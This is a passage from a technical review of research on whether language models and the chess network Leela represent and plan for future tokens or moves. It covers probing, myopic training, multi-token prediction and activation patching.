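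An edit can also follow the wrong direction. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that the boundary a probe learns may not match the way the model represents a property. They edit the hidden state without a probe. To change a singular verb to a plural one, for example, they move the hidden state in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". Their method outperformed earlier ones on a combined measure of whether the intended property changed and whether unrelated ones stayed the same. But it is better suited to controlling a model than to finding a plan, because an edit designed to produce a certain word can succeed even if the model never represented that word in advance.

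Larger edits are less likely to miss the targeted information but do more damage to the model. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions to remove grammatical relations between words, which cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 7%. Deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so most of the loss is weak evidence that BERT uses those relations.

Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model performs equally well with a property suppressed, it does not need that property for the task. It may still use the property when it is available. For example, a model could normally read "accountant" from the hidden state at "is", but work the word out again from "financial records" when a researcher deletes it. To show that a model does not use a later word that probes can decode, a researcher would have to remove it from every position and layer where probes can find it, and confirm with new probes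 that later layers have not restored it. The researcher would also have to show that the same kind of edit changes the output when it targets information that the model does use.

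## Why would training on the next token produce features for later tokens?

Interventions can show which features a model uses, but not why it learned to compute them. The reason isn't obvious for features about later tokens, because training scores each prediction only on the next token. Wu and colleagues developed a theory of how such features could arise and a way to measure how much a model depends on them.

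### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

During training, a language model reads a text of n tokens and predicts the next token at every position. The loss at position i, written ℓ_i, is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total:

ℓ = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n

The model uses the same weights, θ, at every position. To separate their effects, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position has its own copy, θ_1 to θ_n. The loss at position j then depends only on the copies θ_1 to θ_j, because attention never reaches later positions. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. It splits into

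∇_θ ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j,

with every copy set equal to θ. Each term describes how a change in the computation at position i would affect the loss at position j. With three positions, the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at 1 | ∇_{θ_1} ℓ_1 | ∇_{θ_1} ℓ_2 | ∇_{θ_1} ℓ_3 |
| Computation at 2 | 0 | ∇_{θ_2} ℓ_2 | ∇_{θ_2} ℓ_3 |
| Computation at 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇_{θ_3} ℓ_3 |

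The terms on the diagonal improve each position's computation for its own prediction. The off-diagonal terms improve it for later predictions.

In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the loss at "is" measures how well the model predicts "an", and the loss at "an" measures how well it predicts "accountant". A pre-cached feature at "is" would help only with predicting "accountant". The diagonal term at "is" doesn't encourage the model to compute this feature, because the feature doesn't change the loss there. The diagonal term at "an" can train the model to use features already computed at "is", but it can't change those features. Only the off-diagonal term, which connects the computation at "is" to the loss at "an", encourages the model to prepare the feature. Wu and colleagues therefore call the off-diagonal terms the training signals for pre-caching.

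The pseudonymous writer janus (2023) had made much the same point in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong. janus noted that models recall facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as they read its name, even though the next word is almost certainly "is" and the facts don't help predict it. janus expected models to use most of their computation on later tokens whenever the next one is easy to predict.

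The off-diagonal terms work only through hidden states, not through the choice of words. The training text is fixed, so whatever the model predicts after "is", the next token it reads is the "an" in the text. A model therefore gains nothing in training by predicting a word that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen mention a suggestion that this arrangement, called teacher forcing, reduces the pressure to plan. A model that fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a" is penalised for one wrong article, then reads the correct "an" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output.

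### Myopic models and the myopia gap

To find out how much the off-diagonal terms matter, Wu and colleagues define a model that ignores them. If each position has its own weights, the model is myopic when, for every i,

θ̃_i minimises ℓ_i(θ̃_1, …, θ̃_{i−1}, θ_i) over θ_i.

Position 1 gets the weights that are best for its own prediction, regardless of how they affect later predictions. Position 2 then gets the weights that are best for its own prediction, given what position 1 computes, and so on.

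Real models share their weights across positions, which complicates the definition. Minimising ℓ_i(θ, …, θ) would not produce a myopic model, because it would also adjust the earlier computations to help position i. Wu and colleagues instead hold the earlier computations fixed. Shared weights θ̃ are myopic if

θ̃ minimises Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ.

Here θ applies only to the current position, and θ̃ to all earlier ones. The weights are myopic if no other θ would do better on the current tokens, given the past that θ̃ produces.

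The *myopia gap* is then

(lowest ℓ of any myopic model) − (lowest ℓ of any model).

The gap can't be negative, because the second term also includes the myopic models. Wu and colleagues define the breadcrumbs hypothesis as the claim that this gap is small, and say that a model is pre-caching if the hypothesis fails. Both definitions apply to an architecture and a dataset together. A small gap shows that a model could do about as well without pre-caching, but a particular trained model might still pre-cache.

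For a particular model with weights θ*, they define the *local myopia bonus*:

ĉ(θ*) = max_θ Σ_i [ ℓ_i(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓ_i(θ*, …, θ*, θ) ].

This is how much better the current predictions could be if the model stopped preparing for later ones but could still read the hidden states it had already prepared. To estimate it, they freeze the trained model and train a second one with the same architecture, which takes all earlier hidden states from the frozen model and computes only the current position itself. If the second model predicts much better than the original, the original was giving up accuracy on current tokens.

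### An example with room for one feature

An invented model has two positions and can compute only one feature at the first. Without any feature, the loss is 2.0 at each position. Feature A lowers the current loss by 0.3, and feature B lowers the later loss by 0.5. Feature C, which is not available initially, lowers the current loss by 0.4 and the later loss by 0.5.

| Feature at position 1 | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Total |
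|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With only A and B available, the myopic model computes A because B doesn't help its current prediction. The ordinary model computes B because B gives the lower total. The myopia gap is 3.7 − 3.5 = 0.2.

Wu and colleagues split the gap into the sum of two parts, c + d. The bonus, c, is the change in current loss from ignoring later positions, and is never positive. The malus, d, is the resulting change in later loss. Here the myopic model's current loss is 0.3 lower and its later loss is 0.5 higher, so c = −0.3, d = 0.5 and the gap is 0.2.

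The gap can therefore be small even when the model does a lot of pre-caching. If B lowered the later loss by only 0.31, the gap would be 0.01, but the ordinary model's loss at position 1 would still be 0.3 higher than if it computed A there instead of preparing for position 2. The local myopia bonus would be 0.3, because a second model could compute A at position 1 while position 2 still read B from the frozen model. In a real model, c is hard to measure directly because it would take a separate training run for roughly every position, so Wu and colleagues use the local version.

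Once C is available, both models compute it and the gap disappears. The local bonus is also zero, because no other feature would help position 1 more. C helps position 2 as much as B did, but C is a breadcrumb, and the model would have learned it without any off-diagonal term.

The limit of one feature also matters. If position 1 had room for both A and B, the ordinary model would compute both, for a total of 3.2. The gap would be zero by the formal definition, because a model with both features does as well at position 1 as a model with A alone. Both models therefore count as myopic, and the definition uses the better one. But myopic training doesn't reward B, so it would probably produce a model with A alone and a total of 3.7, and an experiment would measure a gap of 0.5. A measured gap can thus include preparation that doesn't make the current token's prediction worse.

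Some evidence suggests that real models are short of room for features. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, divide the gradient as Wu and colleagues do, into a part for the current prediction and a part for later ones. They built a transformer that takes two steps per token. The first step produces hidden states for all later positions to read. The second makes the prediction, and its states remain readable for only 64 tokens. At five model sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this version's loss was 0.042 to 0.068 lower than an ordinary transformer's. A control version that took the same extra step, but used it both to predict and to store information, also beat the ordinary transformer. Its loss was about 0.02 higher than that of the version with separate steps. The separation therefore accounted for roughly a third to a half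 of the improvement, as one would expect if features for the present and features for later displace each other as A and B do. The experiment doesn't measure the myopia gap, however, because Monea and colleagues trained all their models with the off-diagonal terms.

### When myopic training produces a myopic model

Myopic training, which Wu and colleagues also call myopic descent, removes the off-diagonal terms. The model makes its predictions as usual, but the software treats the hidden states from earlier positions as constants when it computes the gradient of the loss at one position. The model can still learn to use those states at later positions.

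It isn't obvious that this procedure leads to a myopic model in the sense defined above. Each update is meant to improve the current position given a fixed past, but because the weights are shared, it changes the past as well. Wu and colleagues prove that the procedure works under three conditions. Let f(x, y) be the total loss when the earlier positions use weights x and the current position uses weights y. Myopic descent repeats the update

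y ← y − η ∇_y f(x, y), with x = y at the start of each step,

where η is the step size. The first condition is that f is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount and so has a single minimum. It must also be *smooth*, so that its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. Finally, it must be *forward-biased*. This means that wherever x = y, the matrix of second derivatives H_yy + H_xy is positive definite, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue is below some bound ρ. H_yy describes how the slope with respect to the current weights changes as those weights change, and H_xy how it changes with the earlier weights. Roughly, the current prediction has to depend more on the current weights than on the earlier ones.

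Under these conditions, myopic descent with a suitable step size converges to myopic weights. In the proof, two runs start from different weights, and each update multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − 1/ρ, so all runs approach the same point.

A one-dimensional example shows why the theorem needs forward bias. Let f(x, y) = ½(y − kx)² + x², where x is the earlier weight and y is the current one. The function is smooth and strongly convex for any k, and the best current weight is k times the earlier one. If k is not 1, the only myopic solution is zero. With learning rate η, the update is y ← y − η(1 − k)y. The weight shrinks towards zero when k = ½, but grows without limit when k = 2, because each step towards the target moves the target twice as far in the same direction.

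Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers because earlier weights affect the current prediction only through attention, while the current weights also act through the multilayer perceptrons. But it is not known whether real transformers meet this condition, and their loss is almost certainly not strongly convex, because reordering the units in a hidden layer gives different weights with the same loss, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum. The theorem makes myopic descent a reasonable method but does not guarantee that a language model trained this way is the best myopic model. If it isn't, the gap between it and the best ordinary model overstates the true gap.

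### Features that arise from shared weights

Even without off-diagonal terms, a feature can appear at a position where it does not help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this *circuit sharing*. For example, in "Her job title is accountant", working out the profession at "is" helps predict the next token, so the diagonal terms train the weights that do it. The same weights operate at "is" in "Someone who handles financial records is" and may compute "accountant" there too, even if this has no effect on which article the model predicts next.

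Myopic training doesn't prevent circuit sharing, so a feature that arises this way would not add to the myopia gap. But it isn't a breadcrumb, since it does nothing for the current prediction. To remove circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues trained models with one set of weights for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest.

One of their artificial tasks shows that circuit sharing can't fully replace pre-caching. Each sequence began with random tokens and continued with the tokens that had most often followed the token "A". A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking each token that follows an "A" in the first layer and collecting the marked tokens in the second. The mark doesn't help predict the next token at the position where it's made, so no diagonal term trains the model to make it, and there is no circuit to share. Myopic models failed to learn the task, with or without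 shared weights.

Rofin and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They estimated how much each part of the gradient contributed to the model's representation of the board. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74 on their scale. The intervals were 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing. So the model learned to represent these squares partly because doing so helped it predict later moves, but apparently more because the same weights were useful elsewhere.

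### Why a small gap does not rule out planning

Myopic training also rewards a model for working out "accountant" in order to choose "an". Suppose this raises the probability of "an" after "is" from 20% to 90%. The loss at that position falls from −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and the diagonal terms alone reward that improvement. If the noun is also useful one step later, it behaves like feature C in the example above and adds nothing to the gap, even though the model is looking ahead.

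The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described the general case in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. In Oesterheld's toy model, one component predicts z_1 from an input and another predicts z_2. The first component is trained without regard to the second's accuracy, but it will still learn to predict z_2 if predicting z_1 requires knowing z_2. janus accordingly distinguishes a model that doesn't use information about the future from one whose only objective is its next prediction. The second kind can still benefit from using information about the future when that improves the next prediction, as in chess, where a good move depends on the opponent's reply.

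The chess network Leela takes in one board at a time, and its loss depends only on its outputs for that board. No loss from a later turn can reach the computation, so if Leela represents later moves, it must have learned to do so because they help with the present one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether representations of future moves influence the current output. Hanna and Ameisen's backward planning condition likewise requires that a later word affect what the model writes before it.

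A large gap would not show look-ahead either, because pre-cached information can be about the past. For example, the mark on tokens that follow an "A" is pre-cached, but it contains no later word.

This also limits what follows from another of Rofin and colleagues' experiments. They removed individual features of the language model Gemma 2 2B and measured the ratio of each feature's effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and found that the maps relied less on features with a high ratio. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that the ability to predict future tokens does not come from implicit planning. The result counts against pre-caching as the main source of that ability. But a model that worked out "accountant"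 in order to write "an" could produce the same pattern, because removing the noun's features at "is" would change the next prediction.

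## How well do models perform when trained to serve only the current token?

When Wu and colleagues trained a small language model myopically, it kept about 94% of the benefit that an ordinary model gets from context. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for small models. But myopic models did far worse on two artificial tasks in which preparing for later tokens matters more, and myopic training seems to hurt larger language models more.

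### A task that needs preparation

In the first task, the model receives a random number x_n at each position, along with a switch z_n that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n.

The model only has to copy the current number, x_n, when the switch is off, but it has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. The sine of x_n is never part of y_n, so computing it at position n can't improve the current prediction. It can help only at the next ten positions, and only if the switch is on at one of them.

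Storing each sine early helps because the transformers in this experiment had just two layers. If the first layer computes sin(10x_n) at every position, the second can add up the ten stored values through attention, which computes weighted sums. A model that doesn't store the sines has to collect ten raw numbers in the second layer and compute all ten sines there at once. Wu and colleagues expected this to work much worse in a network of the same size.

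Their linear probes suggest the ordinary model stored the sines. The probes could read only x_n from the input to the first layer. After the first layer, they could also read sin(10x_n), but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, they could read the earlier ones too, and all ten lay along the same direction in the hidden state, as they would if the model kept their sum there. The probes couldn't have computed the sines on their own, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relation to x.

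Wu and colleagues divided each model's loss by p, the fraction of positions where the sum matters. For comparison, always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

| p | Chance that a stored sine goes unused | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The second column gives (1 − p)^10, the probability that the switch stays off for ten positions. The ordinary model did well even when nine out of ten stored sines went unused. The myopic model was at best about a quarter better than always answering zero, and at p = 1 it was no better.

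This is clear evidence that next-token training can produce pre-caching. But the model has little else to compute at position n, so storing a sine probably interferes very little with predicting the current token. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model will prepare for later tokens when doing so makes it less accurate on the current one. The model also computes the sine from a number it has already received, and uses it as one part of a later answer.

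### GPT-2 on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues then trained four versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from random weights on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The first had ordinary training and the second had myopic training. The third, called "local myopic", used past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model and serves to estimate the local myopia bonus. The fourth had no access to earlier positions, so it predicted each token only from the one before it.

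| Model | Loss | Share of the benefit of context |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 100% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 94% |
| Local myopic | 3.26 | 101% |
| No access to the past | 5.33 | 0% |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05. Myopic training results in a loss that is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's, or about 6% of that reduction. A model that never learns to prepare for later tokens therefore still gets nearly all the benefit of context.

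The local myopia bonus is 3.28 − 3.26 = 0.02, so the ordinary model seems to lose very little accuracy on current tokens. Most of the 0.12 probably comes from features that help predict later tokens without making the current prediction much worse.

When Wu and colleagues tested both models on text from books, the myopic model did better on the first few tokens of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use, but soon fell behind as the earlier text grew longer. We would expect this if the ordinary model uses some of its capacity at early positions to help predict later tokens, making its early predictions worse.

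The gap of 0.12 is small next to the total benefit of context, but language models improve in small steps. When Monea and colleagues increased their ordinary transformer from 131 to 379 million parameters, its loss fell by 0.21. They used different training text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that myopic training could raise loss about as much as substantially shrinking the model.

Rare cases also barely change the average. If preparation lowered the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred, it would add only 0.01 to the gap. A model could therefore prepare extensively for the end of a line of verse, or for the answer to a sum, without much effect on its average loss on web text.

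### Larger models

Wu and colleagues tested whether the gap depends on model size, using eight models from the open Pythia family that range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model further on ten million 64-token passages, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They conclude that pre-caching matters little in small models but is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen also found more planning in larger models when they intervened on Qwen-3.

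The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because both versions started from Pythia's published weights, which came from ordinary training. Wu and colleagues did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch. The starting weights could bias the gap in either direction. The myopic version may keep some pre-cached features from its original training, which would make the gap too small. It may also need longer to recover from the change of method than the experiment allowed, which would make the gap too large.

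Either bias could vary with model size and produce a trend of its own. The training settings also differed between sizes. The 2.8-billion-parameter model processed 64 passages per update and the 70-million-parameter model 512, so the larger model made eight times as many updates. The ordinary and myopic versions of each model used the same settings, but size alone may not explain why the gap between them grew.

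Wu and colleagues also split the gradient of Pythia-410M, at several points in its original training, into a part for the current prediction and a part for later predictions. The part for the current prediction was always larger, and they infer that the next token dominates training. But the size of a gradient doesn't show which features it produces, and a smaller gradient that consistently pushes towards the same feature could still have a large effect.

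### Multiplication and filler tokens

Multiplication gives a model more reason to prepare, because it can start on the product while it is still reading the numbers. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on ten million problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote every number backwards and filled it up with zeros, so that 62 × 31 = 1922 could appear as

2 6 0 0 * 1 3 0 0 = 2 2 9 1 0 0 0 0.

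An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Both models could multiply a three-digit number by an eight-digit one almost perfectly, and both failed to multiply two eight-digit numbers. They differed most on problems of intermediate difficulty. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

The zeros at the end of a number are filler tokens that add no information and are mostly easy to predict, but the model still runs all its layers at each one. Because the numbers are written backwards, the model has read all the digits by the time it reaches the zeros, so it could work on the product there. Ordinary training rewards this through the off-diagonal terms, but myopic training doesn't, because the work doesn't help predict another zero.

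Wu and colleagues tested this with numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten places. Going from five to ten places improved the ordinary model, which reached 99% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers, but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on those pairs from 39% to 5%. They suggest that longer inputs make it harder for attention to find the relevant digits, and that the myopic model gets no benefit from the extra zeros to offset this.

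The ordinary model's improvement is good evidence of pre-caching, because the zeros contain nothing that could help. The size of the myopic model's decline is harder to interpret, since part of it comes from the longer input. The result also comes from a narrow task with a fixed procedure, and Wu and colleagues did not probe the filler positions to see what the model computed there.

They suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything such a model computes would serve its next token. This reason is slightly overstated, since circuit sharing can still produce features at positions where they have no immediate use.

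### Attempts to repeat and extend the result

Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Over ten runs, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap in GPT-2, a much larger model, so the results don't fit a simple rule that the gap grows with model size.

The two studies used slightly different methods. Attention turns each earlier hidden state into a key, which determines how strongly a later position reads from it, and a value, which is what that position receives. Wu and colleagues let the loss at the later position train the weights that produce these keys and values, and blocked only its effect on the earlier hidden states. Rofin and colleagues blocked its effect on these weights too. Their myopic model therefore had less opportunity to learn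 to reuse what it had computed for earlier tokens, which may explain part of the larger gap. They also trained for only 1,000 updates, and more training might have narrowed the gap somewhat.

Rofin and colleagues found that probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both models, so myopic training must have harmed something other than simple syntax. It may have harmed information about the text as a whole, because pre-caching helped the ordinary model learn how far into a story each passage came.

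As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on a large language model trained myopically from scratch. Rofin and colleagues say that retraining a large model is usually too expensive. The largest model trained only myopically in either study is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

The short passages in Wu and colleagues' language experiments are another limitation. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) restricted an ordinary transformer to the nearest 64 tokens, and its loss rose by 0.36. Some of that increase may come from imposing the limit on a model that had learned to read further back. Still, text beyond 64 tokens is clearly useful, and Wu and colleagues' experiments could not measure how much of that benefit depends on pre-caching.

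Kim's main experiment gave a model two separate networks, one to store context and one to predict the next token from what the first had stored. With the same amount of computation, this design's loss was 0.042 to 0.079 lower than an ordinary transformer's at all four sizes tested. A linear probe on the storage network's last layer could easily read the previous token, but it predicted the next token about as badly as a method that uses only the current token. The storage network therefore seems to keep largely a record of the text so far for later positions. It may also hold some information about tokens further ahead, which Kim did not probe for.

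Monea and colleagues' results with a similar design give no sign that storing and predicting interfere more in larger models. The design's advantage over an ordinary transformer grew with model size, but that growth came from its extra computation, since its advantage over a control version with the same extra computation did not grow. This doesn't contradict the Pythia result, because larger models could prepare more for later tokens without that preparation interfering more with the current prediction.

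### Training that rewards later tokens

Other researchers have gone in the opposite direction and rewarded models directly for anticipating later tokens. In multi-token prediction, the model has k output layers, or heads, and at position t it predicts the next k tokens. The loss there is

−(1/k) · Σ_{m=1}^{k} log p_m(x_{t+m} | x_1, …, x_t),

where p_m is the probability from head m. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the loss at "is" now also depends on how well the model predicts "accountant". The model no longer needs an off-diagonal term, or a benefit for the article, to learn a feature for the noun.

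In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a graph with two paths leading from a start node. The model had to write the path that reached a given goal. A model trained only to predict the next token was right 50% of the time, no better than choosing a path at random, and more data did not help. Training a model to predict one further token as well raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. Both models used only the ordinary next-token head to write their answers.

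Only the first step on this graph requires looking ahead. In training, the model always receives the correct earlier nodes, so after the first step it can follow the connections without using the goal. The off-diagonal terms don't help much, because the later nodes are already easy to predict. Huang and colleagues also tried a graph that branches at every step, which removes this shortcut. Next-token training began to work on this graph, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

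They analysed a simplified two-layer transformer to find out why. With multi-token prediction, the first layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second finds the node that leads to it. The extra head reads the first layer directly, which gives that layer its own training signal. In next-token training, the signals for the two layers are entangled. Huang and colleagues saw the same attention patterns in an eight-layer model. If these patterns reflect how the model chooses the current node, the model is looking ahead, because its choice depends on a later node. However, that later node is the goal, which the prompt already names.

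The benefit of multi-token prediction varies a lot between tasks. On logic puzzles in which a model must find values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target number, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured mutual information between hidden states and found that multi-token prediction reduced myopic behaviour only modestly.

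In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, some with multi-token prediction and some with their own LightMTP method, which has the model predict its own later hidden states. Linear probes could generally read later tokens more accurately in these models than in models trained on next-token prediction, but the models often got worse at predicting the next token. For the same gain in probe accuracy, the worst methods lost about a hundred times as much next-token performance as the best version of LightMTP.

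On Countdown, the best LightMTP model solved 56.7% of problems with new targets, compared with 46.4% after next-token training. The target was also more often still reachable after its first equation. Czinczoll and colleagues take this as evidence that the model plans ahead. But a model could also learn which first steps tend to work without calculating the later ones, and they did not intervene on its hidden states to test which explanation is right.

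One variant had an extra loss term that made the hidden states at different positions less alike. Probes could then read later tokens even better, but the model became slightly worse at predicting text.

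## What was found inside the chess network Leela?

Jenner and colleagues found that the chess network Leela holds information about the move it will make on its next turn. When they disturbed that information, Leela often missed the right move on its current turn. Their evidence is stronger than most of the evidence from language models because they intervened on the network as well as probing it. But it comes from a narrow selection of puzzles, and in most of them the winning side gives up a piece.

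### A network that sees one board at a time

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine with two parts. A neural network takes in a board position, gives every legal move a probability and estimates which side will win. A search program then explores many possible continuations, using the network's outputs to choose them, and plays the move it has explored most. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search program, so anything they found had to happen within a single run of the network. A slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

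The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, although Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put the same network at about 95 million. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every layer has one hidden state of 768 numbers per square. Unlike in a language model, attention runs in both directions, and any square can collect information from any other. After the last layer, the network turns each square's hidden state into two vectors, a for moves that start on the square and b for moves that end there. The score for moving a piece from square i to square j is

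score(i → j) = a_i · b_j,

and the network converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. A move's score therefore depends directly on only two squares. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares where those moves start or end.

The network learned from games that an earlier version of Leela had played with search. Sandmann and colleagues describe the training target as the share of its visits, v(m), that the search gave to each move m. If p(m) is the network's probability for that move, training lowers

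−Σ_m v(m) · log p(m).

The search follows many continuations before it produces these shares, and the network has to match them in one run. Looking ahead would help, but the training doesn't require it, because a network could instead learn which board features tend to go with which moves.

Leela keeps no hidden states from one turn to the next, so it can't be pre-caching a later move for its next run. The original network took in the seven preceding boards along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues trained it further until it played equally well without the earlier boards, and gave it only the current board in their experiments.

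### How the researchers chose the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the 3rd move is the first player's second turn. In their main example, white moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and white then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Chess players call this sequence of best moves for both sides the *principal variation*. The first move gives up a knight, and is right only because the rook can then checkmate on h4.

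The puzzles came from a collection of 900,000 on Lichess, each with a single winning move. At first the team used puzzles like these without much filtering. The results were noisy and the effects often small, probably, as Jenner later wrote, because familiar patterns were enough to solve many of the puzzles. The researchers then brought in a much weaker chess network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

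- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%. In the example, these moves are the knight to g6 and the rook to h4.
- Leela gave each of the same moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply, here the pawn's capture, at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the collection. With the condition on Leela, the researchers know which moves to look for inside the network. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be following any of many wrong lines. Without the condition on the reply, the player's 3rd move would depend on which reply the opponent chose, so there would be no single move to look for.

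Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, and did not adjust them to improve their results. Still, they selected positions especially likely to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela uses it everywhere. In an online discussion of the paper, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The experiments can therefore show that Leela is capable of look-ahead, but not how much of its play depends on it.

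### Replacing the hidden state of one square

The first experiment used activation patching, which needs a second, slightly different board to take activations from. If that board differed too much from the original, nearly every hidden state would differ too, and patching would reveal little. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each board by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept changes that lowered Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but barely affected that of Little Demon 2, a weaker network. They rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often created an even stronger move, such as capturing an exposed queen. From the rest, they picked the change that altered Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

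In the example, the altered square is h6. It lies between h4 and the black king on h8, so a piece there would block the rook's check.

The researchers then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the hidden state of one square at one layer with the one from the altered board, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the right move. For a move with probability p, these are

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

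In the example, h6 had the largest effect in an early layer, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer, g6 had the largest effect, because the knight lands there and the network computes the move's score partly from that square. In the layers between, h4 had the largest effect, though the rook doesn't reach it until the 3rd move.

The same pattern held on average across all the puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the 1st move's target square. That effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it picks the strongest of about 61 squares in each puzzle, but the 3rd move's target square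 still had more than three times the effect. The results were similar when the researchers measured Leela's estimate of its chance of winning instead of its choice of move.

The squares of the 2nd move were not unusually important. This is a little surprising, because a network that played through the line one move at a time would presumably need to represent the pawn's capture. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding it doesn't make the 1st move look worse. If Leela didn't represent the pawn's capture, the knight would seem safe on g6. Leela may also represent the reply in a form that patching misses, since *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later decoded the opponent's moves with probes. Jenner and colleagues also don't know why the square where the rook starts,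 d4, matters so much less than the square where it lands.

Patching shows that Leela's choice of the knight move depends on information stored at h4, but not what that information is. It could be the rook's future move, or a fact about the present board, such as whether a rook on h4 would have a clear line to the king. One reader of the paper objected that a network that had only learned to recognise this kind of mate would need that fact too.

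### Cutting the connection between two squares

If the information at h4 influences the knight move, it has to reach g6. Each layer of Leela has 24 attention heads that work in parallel, for a total of 360 in the network. Each head has its own table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information each square takes in from every other. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, and one head had a much larger average effect than any other. They call it L12H12, for head 12 in layer 12.

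In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move to an earlier one. The computation itself still runs forward through the layers.

They then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights Leela uses on each board. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. The result also fits the patching experiment, in which the 3rd move's target square was important around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target square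 dominated after layer 12.

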